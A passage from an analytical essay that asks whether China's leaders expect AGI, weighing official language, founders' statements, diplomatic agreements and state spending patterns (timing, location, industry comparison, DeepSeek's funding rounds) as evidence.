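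ChinaTalk's Believer quotes Gao Wen, who runs a state laboratory in Shenzhen and once briefed Xi on AI. Gao wrote in *People's Daily* in February 2025 that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI, and called AI a "strategic commanding height" in competition between great powers. ChinaTalk's Skeptic quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who oversees science policy, as saying China wouldn't join in unrestrained international competition. The Believer dismisses this as diplomacy meant to calm the Americans.

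Baidu had a demonstration version of its chatbot ready in March 2023, but regulators made it wait months for a licence before the public could use it. The Skeptic also argues that a government afraid of losing a race would have moved faster. The delay applied to public release, and Baidu could keep training models in the meantime, so it is better evidence of the Party's caution about chatbot output than of its view of AGI.

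ChinaTalk concludes that the Skeptic has the better case, especially on government policy. It also criticises the question, because "China" has no single view. The debate took place before AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan. ChinaTalk said it would reconsider if Beijing radically pooled resources and changed its public tone, but one clause in the plan is only a small change of tone.

### If AGI grows out of robots

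CSET, the Georgetown research centre, rejects the assumption on both sides of that debate that money for robots and factories is not spent on AGI. It argues that the Chinese state supports several routes to AGI at once, including large language models, brain-inspired AI, brain-computer interfaces and embodied AI. Embodied AI runs in machines that act in the physical world and learn from it, and several leading Chinese scientists think it is the route most likely to produce an early form of AGI.

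They reason that a machine acting in the world gets feedback when it makes a mistake, such as when a door doesn't open or a box falls. It can collect new data for as long as it runs, learn without people labelling examples, and pass on what it learns to other machines. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), describes a similar loop in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. Engineers first build a "brain", then give it hands and feet, and use the results of its actions to update the model.

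CSET sees no contradiction between practical AI and the pursuit of AGI, because the same purchase can serve both. Suppose a warehouse buys a thousand robots. When one of them drops a box, its model adjusts, and the other 999 get the improvement overnight. The owner gets fewer broken boxes, and a scientist who believes in the embodied route to AGI gets a slightly better model of the physical world. CSET's city-scale example is Wuhan.

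Some official texts support CSET on this point. In May 2023, Beijing's city government promised to explore "new paths" to 通用人工智能 through embodied and brain-inspired systems. A Shanghai notice from April 2025 lists embodied intelligence as a subfield of 通用人工智能. The Five-Year Plan mentions embodied AI and AGI in the same sentence.

CSET's claim is the strongest objection to the view that Beijing cares only about adoption. An analyst might start with a 20% chance that China's leaders expect AGI, and assume that leaders who expect it are half as likely as other leaders to spend heavily on robots (0.4 against 0.8). Heavy spending on robots would then lower the estimate to 11%. If CSET is right, leaders who expect AGI are just as likely to spend heavily on robots, so both probabilities are 0.8 and the estimate stays at 20%.

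So the objection removes evidence against AGI expectations without providing any in their favour. It also makes the claim that Beijing is pursuing AGI very hard to refute, because almost any technology budget fits that claim if chatbots, robots, brain research and factory software are all routes to AGI. Defenders of the claim need to name something that a government on the embodied route would do and an ordinary industrial planner wouldn't. One candidate is collecting data from many companies' robots and training a shared general model on it. If each company in Wuhan keeps its data and improves only its own machines, the theory isn't guiding the policy, even if the scientists believe it.

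The people who hold the theory are also mostly scientists. A leader worried about an ageing workforce would buy the same robots without having heard of the theory. Even a leader who accepted it would probably expect a long wait, because building and installing enough machines takes years.

### Cities and ministries that repeat the phrase

China's leaders use plans to tell officials and companies what to support, and drafters choose the wording for its effect on those readers. A leader who expected AGI could leave it out to avoid alarming Washington or setting off a rush to build AGI parks, and one who didn't expect it could allow a brief mention to please scientists, with little sacrifice in either case.

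Local officials, who have career reasons to echo the centre, then repeat its language in their own plans. Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市"十五五"人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), the city's five-year plan for AI, sets a target of more than 90% adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2030, which repeats the national AI Plus target. Chongqing's figure therefore adds no evidence about what anyone in Beijing believes, and the same figure from thirty other provinces and cities wouldn't either.

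The term 通用人工智能 ("general AI") also spread to local events after the Politburo used it. Within eight months, Ulanqab, a data-centre city in Inner Mongolia, was hosting a "general AI" competition for more than 120 companies. A contest in Anhui drew over 300 teams, and some winners could get provincial subsidies if they set up their projects there. Johnson presents these events as local steps towards AGI, but they look at least as much like a way of attracting companies.

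The industry ministry also made "AGI" a focus of a funding round. According to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, the projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, about 1% the size of xAI's cluster in 2024. The ministry's other focus areas were humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse.

Johnson and Chan also disagree about Beijing's 2023 city measures. Johnson considers them the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. Chan finds that the drafters use "AI" and "AGI" almost interchangeably and offer the usual support for compute, data and applications. Both descriptions seem accurate, since the measures cover research on new paths to AGI as well as uses in medicine and finance. The national plan's clause on exploring paths to AGI closely resembles the city's wording from three years earlier, so its drafters may have reused a familiar phrase rather than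 expressed a new belief.

### Founders who say they want AGI

Private founders are much more direct. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024, "Our destination is AGI", using the English letters, which avoids the ambiguity of the Chinese term. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, went furthest. In a speech in autumn 2025, he called AGI a certainty and said AI would then become artificial superintelligence, which surpasses people and improves itself.

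Wu also expects AGI to be able to do more than 80% of what people can do. Wages make up about half of the world's GDP, so he thinks AGI would create the world's largest industry.

These statements are better evidence of what their speakers believe than official plans are of what Xi believes, because they are specific and some of the speakers control large budgets. Wu's company committed more than 380 billion yuan over three years to cloud and AI hardware. But talking about AGI helps founders recruit researchers and attract investors, and Wu sells the computing power that an AGI boom would need. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, has said that the most powerful AI is far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to get there. Baidu invests in AI too, so investing in AI evidently doesn't require a belief in AGI.

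Even the enthusiasts are vague about when AGI will arrive. Chan contrasts them with Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, who predicted in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. The nearest Chinese equivalent Chan found came from a senior DeepSeek researcher, who warned that AI could take over human work in 10 to 20 years. These remarks are all at least nine months old, and the founders may have shortened their timelines since.

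China's leaders have heard the founders' views. Liang met Xi and Premier Li Qiang in early 2025, and Li invited MiniMax's founder to a meeting in early 2026. Liang and Li reportedly discussed the government's annual work report. The report that followed promoted AI Plus, wide use of large models, and phones and computers with built-in AI. ChinaTalk's Skeptic concludes that if Liang went to argue for AGI, he did not succeed.

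### Human control and "super intelligence"

Xi spoke at length about AI in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, but Xinhua's transcript doesn't contain the words for AGI or superintelligence. He grouped AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and called it a new engine of economic growth. This is very close to the attitude Chan attributes to Chinese policymakers.

Other parts of the speech are harder to reconcile with the view that AI is an ordinary technology. Xi asked how people should get along with machines once the machines begin to think. He said AI must always remain under human control, and that the faster it advances, the more promptly governments must improve their safeguards against losing control of it. Discussing Chinese thinkers who worry about existential risk, ChinaTalk's Believer points out that nobody fears an AI they think will never be powerful. Xi's words are therefore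 some evidence that he thinks very powerful AI is possible, but weaker evidence than the same words from an American lab would be, because Chinese officials also talk about control when they mean controlling companies and online speech.

Xi was speaking to foreign governments, and he would be very unlikely to tell them that China was racing to AGI even if it were. He celebrated the new Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization and offered 5,000 training places to developing countries. He also objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security in AI, clearly referring to American chip controls.

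Two months later, an agreement with China did include the word "superintelligence", but the term came from Washington. After Xi's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's new name for AI in general, which the White House said both sides had agreed to use.

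*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that China's uses "AI" wherever the American one uses "SI" (superintelligence). When reporters asked about the difference, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China respected the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The reply politely avoided adopting the term. Counting mentions of superintelligence in US–China agreements would therefore measure Trump's vocabulary rather than China's.

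Xi's request in those talks was more modest. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports China's account, which was that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Two governments worried about cyberattacks with current models would have good reason to set up an incident channel, even if neither expected AGI.

Xi again called for cooperation on AI safety when he met Trump in Shenzhen in November, while Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would be little evidence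 that either government expects AGI, because even a government that expected AI to improve little would want a person to approve the targets of today's drones.

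## Tests that compare timing, place and what is bought

Leaders can easily put a phrase in a plan or leave it out, but moving money is harder. The pattern of spending may therefore reveal motives that official language and the spending total don't. An analyst can check when spending rises, where it goes, whether AI gets more than other favoured industries, and exactly what the money buys.

### When spending rises

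A timing test compares the dates and sizes of one kind of payer's spending decisions with the dates of events that each affect only one motive. If AGI expectations drive the spending, it should rise after a surprising advance in AI. Stimulus should follow a slump, and spending on self-sufficiency should follow new American controls. Officials who want promotion should spend more after Beijing announces a new priority or a new political term begins.

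Events of all these kinds occurred within about nine weeks in late 2022. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China on 7 October. A Communist Party congress opened on 16 October and began a new political term. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. On 7 December China dropped most of its zero-Covid rules, near the end of a year in which its economy grew by 3% against a target of about 5.5%.

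Suppose a payer's AI spending rose by 30 billion yuan in 2023 because of the AI advance (ChatGPT), the slump, the controls and the new political term. An analyst who knows only the total can't tell how much each one added. ChatGPT could account for all 30 billion or none of it, and more precise spending figures wouldn't help. Seeing one of the four occur alone would help. If Washington later tightened its controls in an otherwise quiet year and spending rose by 12 billion, the analyst could estimate that the controls also added about 12 billion in 2023, which would leave about 18 billion for the other three.

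The dates of the national chip fund's three phases, 2014, 2019 and 2024, fit more than one explanation. Wang places the second phase after China's "AlphaGo moment" (AlphaGo was the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players) and the third after ChatGPT. But the second also came a few months after Washington restricted sales to Huawei, and the third came 18 months after ChatGPT and 19 months after the October controls. A fund that simply needed refilling every five years would also have produced these dates. The sizes of the phases are slightly more informative. The second was 47% larger than the first, and the third 69% larger than the second, so something may have added urgency by 2024, but the sizes don't show what.

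Several events also coincided in January 2025. The finance and industry ministries set up the national AI fund days after new American chip controls. DeepSeek released R1, its reasoning model, on 20 January, and OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres, the next day. The same month, the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan of AI support over five years. The bank probably began planning this before R1 and Stargate were announced, rather than in response to them, because several ministries attended the launch and a plan of that kind usually takes longer than a few weeks to prepare. Chinese banks also start their annual lending in January, so large promises are common then.

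The plan's contents don't suggest a sudden belief in AGI either. ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that the 1 trillion yuan also covers AI in robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and small aircraft.

Actual spending is an even worse guide to the date of a decision, because companies can't spend money on chips they can't get. Rhodium Group found that Tencent's capital spending trended lower in 2025, the year of DeepSeek's breakthrough, because it had trouble obtaining AI chips. AI capital spending across the surveyed companies grew by 33% that year. Rhodium expects it to double in 2026, when SMIC is supplying more chips and Nvidia's are easier to get. Much of the change is in supply, so an analyst who matched these growth rates to AI news might wrongly conclude that companies became convinced of AGI in 2026.

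Commitments are better evidence than spending. About five weeks after R1 came out, Alibaba promised its 380 billion yuan for cloud and AI hardware, more than its total capital spending in the previous ten years. That timing fits a response to an advance in AI and has no obvious connection with stimulus. It doesn't show whether Alibaba believed in AGI or expected cloud customers to want much more AI soon, and in any case it is evidence about a private company.

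Local governments set up an average of 238 venture funds a year from 2013 to 2018 but only about 115 a year from 2019, according to SCCEI, which attributes the drop to the slowing economy and stricter rules. If slumps simply led officials to create more funds, the number should have risen. It is also hard to see AGI expectations in these figures, because fund creation peaked before ChatGPT was released. However, the data stop in 2023, and the average could hide a rise in that final year.

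The national Eastern Data, Western Computing programme, which builds computing hubs where power is cheap, avoids some of the clustering. It started in February 2022, months before both ChatGPT and the October controls, so neither can explain it. The property slump had begun by then, but planners had proposed the programme in May 2021, before the worst of the slump. Ordinary digital industrial policy is probably enough to explain the programme.

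### Where it goes

Economists would usually test the motives of local officials with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once. For city i in year t, it could be

Iᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + βFᵢₜ + γTᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

where I is AI investment by the city government and its companies, as a share of the city's economy. F is fiscal stress, such as the gap between the city's spending and its revenue, and T is the number of years its party secretary has been in office. The city effect α covers lasting differences such as a cold climate. The year effect λ covers whatever changes equally for every city in a given year, and ε is everything else.

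If cities use AI projects to fight a slump, β should be positive. If their leaders want promotion, investment should peak early in a term, so that projects can open before the leaders change posts. A single γ can only describe a steady rise or fall, so a careful study would estimate a separate effect for each year in office.

We can't predict β or γ from central leaders' expectation of AGI, because that expectation is the same for every city. The following invented figures, in yuan per 1,000 yuan of local output, show where its effect appears. The two party secretaries took office in the same year.

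| | AI investment in 2025 | AI investment in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A, where land revenue collapses | 20 | 35 | +15 |
| City B, where land revenue holds up | 10 | 20 | +10 |

City A's investment rose by 5 more than City B's, and the regression attributes that 5 to fiscal stress. The other 10, which the two cities have in common, goes into the year effect. It may reflect a new conviction in Beijing that AGI is near, or equally a national construction programme, a better supply of chips or a trend among mayors. The regression can't separate these causes because it estimates only their sum.

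Removing the year effects wouldn't solve this, because the analyst could then mistake some of the national changes for effects of fiscal stress or tenure. Adding a measure of Beijing's belief wouldn't help, even if one existed. It would have a single value each year, so the year effects would already account for all of its variation. More cities wouldn't help either, because 300 cities over ten years provide 3,000 observations of local conditions but only ten of Beijing's belief.

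An analyst could get around the problem by comparing places that a national belief should affect differently. If central leaders came to expect AGI after a breakthrough, they should direct money to cities that already had frontier labs, such as Beijing and Hangzhou. The analyst could add a term θLᵢAₜ, where L is 1 for those cities and 0 for others, and A measures advances in AI. A positive θ would mean that funding rose more in lab cities than elsewhere when AI advanced. The test should use only central money, because a rise in local money might show only that Hangzhou's officials recognised a growing industry. Even then, a planner who wanted profitable AI companies would favour the same cities.

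Some of the necessary data exists. *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (2025), a study of Chinese start-ups, identifies 3,231 AI policies that provincial governments issued between 2011 and 2020. It uses the number in force in each province to help estimate how AI affects companies. The same counts could serve as the outcome in a test that compares places. But they cover provinces, not cities, they end before ChatGPT's release, and they give a minor tax break the same weight as a billion-yuan fund.

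Cheng and colleagues' study of the budget reform is the closest to this regression, though it covers all industries and leaves out leaders' tenure. The shift they found from subsidies to state venture investment was a local response to a fiscal constraint. The spread of state funds into poorer regions is also consistent with local motives, and SCCEI attributes it partly to local reinvestment rules.

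Even a test meant only to measure local motives can go wrong in several ways. Fiscal stress also leaves a city with less money to build with, so a β of zero could mean two strong effects cancel out. Many local leaders change jobs around Party congresses, which makes the effect of tenure hard to separate from the effect of the year. Cities also take projects from each other. If fiscal stress leads City A to attract a 5 billion yuan project that City B would otherwise have had, the gap between them grows by 10 billion yuan while national investment doesn't change.

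### How AI compares with other favoured industries

Beijing has favoured many industries, and money has usually rushed into them. According to *Financing Entrepreneurship and Innovation in China* (2021), a survey of research on Chinese start-up finance, a 2017 study found that the Five-Year Plan for 2011–2015 drew too much venture capital into the industries it targeted. A rush into AI therefore needs no special explanation unless it exceeds the rush into other priority industries.

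An analyst could measure the excess by subtracting the average increase in state support for comparable industries from the increase for AI over the same period. If AI support rose from 50 to 100 while support for electric vehicles, solar power and chips rose from 50 to 80 on average, the excess would be 20. The excess should be near zero if only guidance funds and promotion incentives drive the spending, and large if a belief that AGI is near and decisive also drives it.

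The pattern of entry looks familiar, judging by figures that Wang has collected.

| Industry | The rush | The aftermath |
|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | About 500 ventures in 2015–2019 | About 400 closed as subsidies ended |
| Large language models | At least 130 models by mid-2023 | Price war cut the cost of using models by more than 90% |
| Data centres | More than 500 projects proposed in 2023–2024 | More than 100 scrapped |
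| Humanoid robots | More than 150 manufacturers within two years of national guidelines | Too early to tell |

Solar manufacturing also went through overcapacity and falling prices. Neither the car boom nor the solar boom depended on expectations of AGI, so crowding and waste in AI are not evidence of such expectations. One difference is that ChatGPT, not a new priority list, set off the language-model boom. That suggests companies were reacting to the technology, but the usefulness of chatbots would have been enough reason to invest, even for companies that didn't expect AGI.

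Comparing amounts of money is harder. The chip fund's three phases total about 687 billion yuan, more than eleven times the national AI fund's 60 billion. The two funds are reasonably comparable because both buy shares, but much of the support for electric vehicles came as subsidies and tax breaks, which the state doesn't get back. A 10 billion yuan subsidy costs the state 10 billion, while buying 10 billion yuan of shares and later selling them for 7 billion costs it 3 billion before interest. A fair comparison between AI, electric vehicles and solar power would have to convert every loan, share purchase, tax break and plot of cheap land into its cost to the state, over the same stage of each industry's growth. Wang gives a similar warning about comparing the chip fund with American chip subsidies.

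Official investment plans allow a rougher comparison. Everlyn and colleagues report that planned power-grid investment for 2026–2030, at 5 trillion yuan, is about 40% above the previous five years. The estimate for computing networks over the same period is only a third above the NDRC's figure for 2021–2025. The two computing totals may differ in coverage, and part of the grid investment will supply data centres. Still, a leadership that thought computing power would decide the balance of power within five years would be unlikely to plan slower growth for computing than for grids, unless it thought electricity was the main bottleneck or expected companies to invest more than the estimate.

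State money has also become more important in industries unrelated to AI. Foreign investors took part in 54.8% of Chinese venture investment by value in 2018 and roughly 20% in 2023, according to Wang, and state-owned capital supplied 82% of new money for venture funds in 2024. An AI start-up, like a drug company, may therefore have a state shareholder because other investors left.

The comparison fails most clearly with chips. If leaders support chips because they expect AGI, subtracting chip support from AI support removes the effect the analyst wants to measure. Electric vehicles and solar power don't have this problem, but they are mature industries with exports and factories in many provinces. Even if AI received far more support than a comparison industry, the reason could be its military uses or its potential to make every other industry more productive.

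### What the money buys

Analysts can distinguish motives for spending by looking at what the money buys, which total spending doesn't show. Leaders who expect AGI soon should fund frontier model training and large clusters of connected chips for the best labs. Those who want self-sufficiency should favour chip factories, and those who want productivity should favour applications. Officials seeking promotion build computing centres in many places, whether or not anyone can use the centres together. This test requires data on how much each payer spends on each purpose. Capital budgets rarely include that breakdown, because a company can train a model on the same chips that serve its customers.

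The available evidence on central government spending mostly counts against the idea that Beijing expects AGI soon. The government has put far more money into chips than into AI labs. The Skeptic in a ChinaTalk debate notes that an earlier state "megaproject" for AI spent only about $300 million, divided among dozens of small research projects. The same debate includes an estimate that China added more than 1 million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for several clusters of 100,000, but they went into many smaller clusters, some of them underused. A chip shortage explains why China has fewer chips than America, but not why they are spread across so many clusters.

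The government could pool more data centres without seizing private ones. State carriers own about a third of China's data-centre capacity, or some 8 gigawatts by Everlyn and colleagues' count, and a training cluster of 100,000 chips needs roughly 150 megawatts. Power and floor space therefore don't prevent a national training cluster, though many of the carriers' buildings are probably unsuitable and the government would still have to obtain the chips.

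Chinese AI labs raise little private money by American standards. Chinese AI start-ups raised more than 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI alone raised about $172 billion, according to Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. Stan puts private AI investment in 2025 at $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States. These figures exaggerate the gap because they leave out much of the state's funding. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, repeats a caution from Stanford's AI Index that reported private investment isn't directly comparable with state-backed finance.

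### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

DeepSeek is the most useful single case, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, openly pursues AGI. He has said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models," a remark Stan quoted in November 2026. If central leaders had expected AGI soon and thought it decisive, they would hardly have left the country's best-known lab short of money.

Liang had not been looking for much help, so DeepSeek's earlier lack of money was partly his choice and is weaker evidence about the state than it first appears. Until 2026 the company was funded entirely by High-Flyer, the hedge fund he also founded, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). In the first round, in June, Liang put in 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan himself, which kept him in control. In July DeepSeek put off signing agreements for a second round,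 partly because online reports about his comments to investors had frustrated him, Fortune (2026) reported. The company later raised its target for that round from 50 billion yuan to about 105.5 billion because so many investors wanted to join.

State funds joined both rounds of the 2026 financing. In May, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that the national chip fund was due to be a lead investor in a 70 billion yuan round. The round that closed was smaller, and the state investor on record was the national AI fund, which took a minor stake. Since the AI fund's money came from the chip fund, the early report may have named the parent fund instead.

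| | First round (June 2026) | Second round (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | About 50 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| Value of DeepSeek | $52–59 billion | About $92 billion |
| Tencent | About 10 billion yuan | About 10 billion yuan |
| State-linked investors | National AI fund, about 1 billion yuan | China Mobile and a Citic Securities entity, about 8 billion yuan each; China Telecom, amount unknown |

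The yuan amounts for the second round are the reported total multiplied by the shares in registration records, as Yicai reported them. That total looks right because the investors' partnership holds 17.3% of a company valued at 615.5 billion yuan, a stake worth about 106 billion yuan.

Known state-linked money rose from about 1 billion yuan to more than 16 billion within four months. This is some of the better evidence that parts of the Chinese state have come to value frontier labs, but it doesn't prove that they expect AGI. Citic Securities belongs to a state-owned group but may be investing for clients. An appliance maker (Midea), a carmaker (Geely) and a travel site (Ctrip) joined the same round, and presumably none of them needed a view on AGI to want shares in a company whose value was rising so fast. The two large state-linked stakes together come to less than 3% of DeepSeek, too little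 to direct its research.

A leaked transcript of Liang's meeting with investors in May, if genuine, gives his account of DeepSeek's computing power and funding. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, published it, warning that speech-recognition software and AI had produced the text and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. In it, Liang puts DeepSeek's computing power at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, roughly a tenth of what leading American labs have. He also says DeepSeek has to earn money because "the government won't give me a single cent", in the translation by The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology. The state's later purchases don't contradict this, since it received shares in return.

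Liang also complains in the transcript that China spreads its resources thin across far too many companies building foundation models, while the United States has about three. He expects competition to reduce China's to three or four. A government in a hurry to reach AGI could have forced that consolidation. Instead, state investors hold stakes in DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu at once, which is sensible diversification for a fund but would slow an attempt to reach AGI first.

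After the second round, DeepSeek may be shorter of chips than of cash. Mainland sellers were asking about 750,000 yuan for each H200 in October. At that price, 105.5 billion yuan would buy about 140,000, seven times the computing power in the transcript, though Beijing's limits on Nvidia purchases would prevent such a purchase. Logan Wright of Rhodium thinks finance will matter more than chips for the industry in the long run. Stan reports that the STAR 50, a Shanghai technology index, had fallen 43% since late July. If private investors retreat, the state will have to decide whether to replace them, and that decision would be better evidence than its joining a round that already had too many buyers.

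Two problems limit the composition test. Brookings attributes Chinese developers' choices both to constraints on the industry and to Beijing's priorities, so a lab may build applications because it can't get enough chips for anything larger. And if some officials think AGI will come from embodied AI, money for robots may count as AGI spending.

### Ratings, and evidence that would discriminate better

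| Test | Evidence for AGI expectations | Evidence against | Value for judging central leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Alibaba's large pledge soon after R1 | Local fund creation peaked before ChatGPT; the chip fund grows every five years | Weak, because events cluster |
| Place | None so far | State funds spread into poorer regions | Almost none, though good for local motives |
| Other industries | AI has its own national fund | Rush resembles electric vehicles; planned growth is slower than for grids | Weak to moderate, because amounts are hard to compare |
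| Composition | State-linked money in DeepSeek rose to more than 16 billion yuan | Chips get far more than labs; compute is scattered | Moderate, and the best of the four |

The following observations would have much higher likelihood ratios than anything in the table.

- Central leaders pool chips from the state carriers and private companies for one frontier training project. Industrial policy gives them little reason to do this, since it would anger the companies and empty other data centres. A cluster of that size would also be hard to hide, because of the power it needs.
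- Beijing cuts another top priority, such as chip factories or weapons, to pay for training. A cut of this kind would show what leaders will give up for AI.
- Regulators let labs import every foreign training chip they can get, over the objections of Chinese chipmakers. This would mainly be evidence of short timelines.
- Central money for frontier labs jumps after an advance in AI that comes without a slump, a new American control or a new plan. A single clean case would be worth more than all the events of January 2025.
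- Officials stop labs from publishing their best models. In the transcript Liang promises to release even his strongest ones, which a government that thought AGI near and decisive would have reason to forbid. Fear of cyberattacks could lead to the same ban, so the stated grounds and the models covered would matter.
- The finance and labour ministries start planning for machines to replace most office work, for example by changing how China funds pensions. Growth forecasts far above the current 4.2% would point the same way.
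- Beijing lets a leading lab run out of money or chips while it goes on paying for factories and applications. This would be strong evidence against a near-term AGI expectation, provided that officials knew of the shortage and no rival lab was getting the resources instead.
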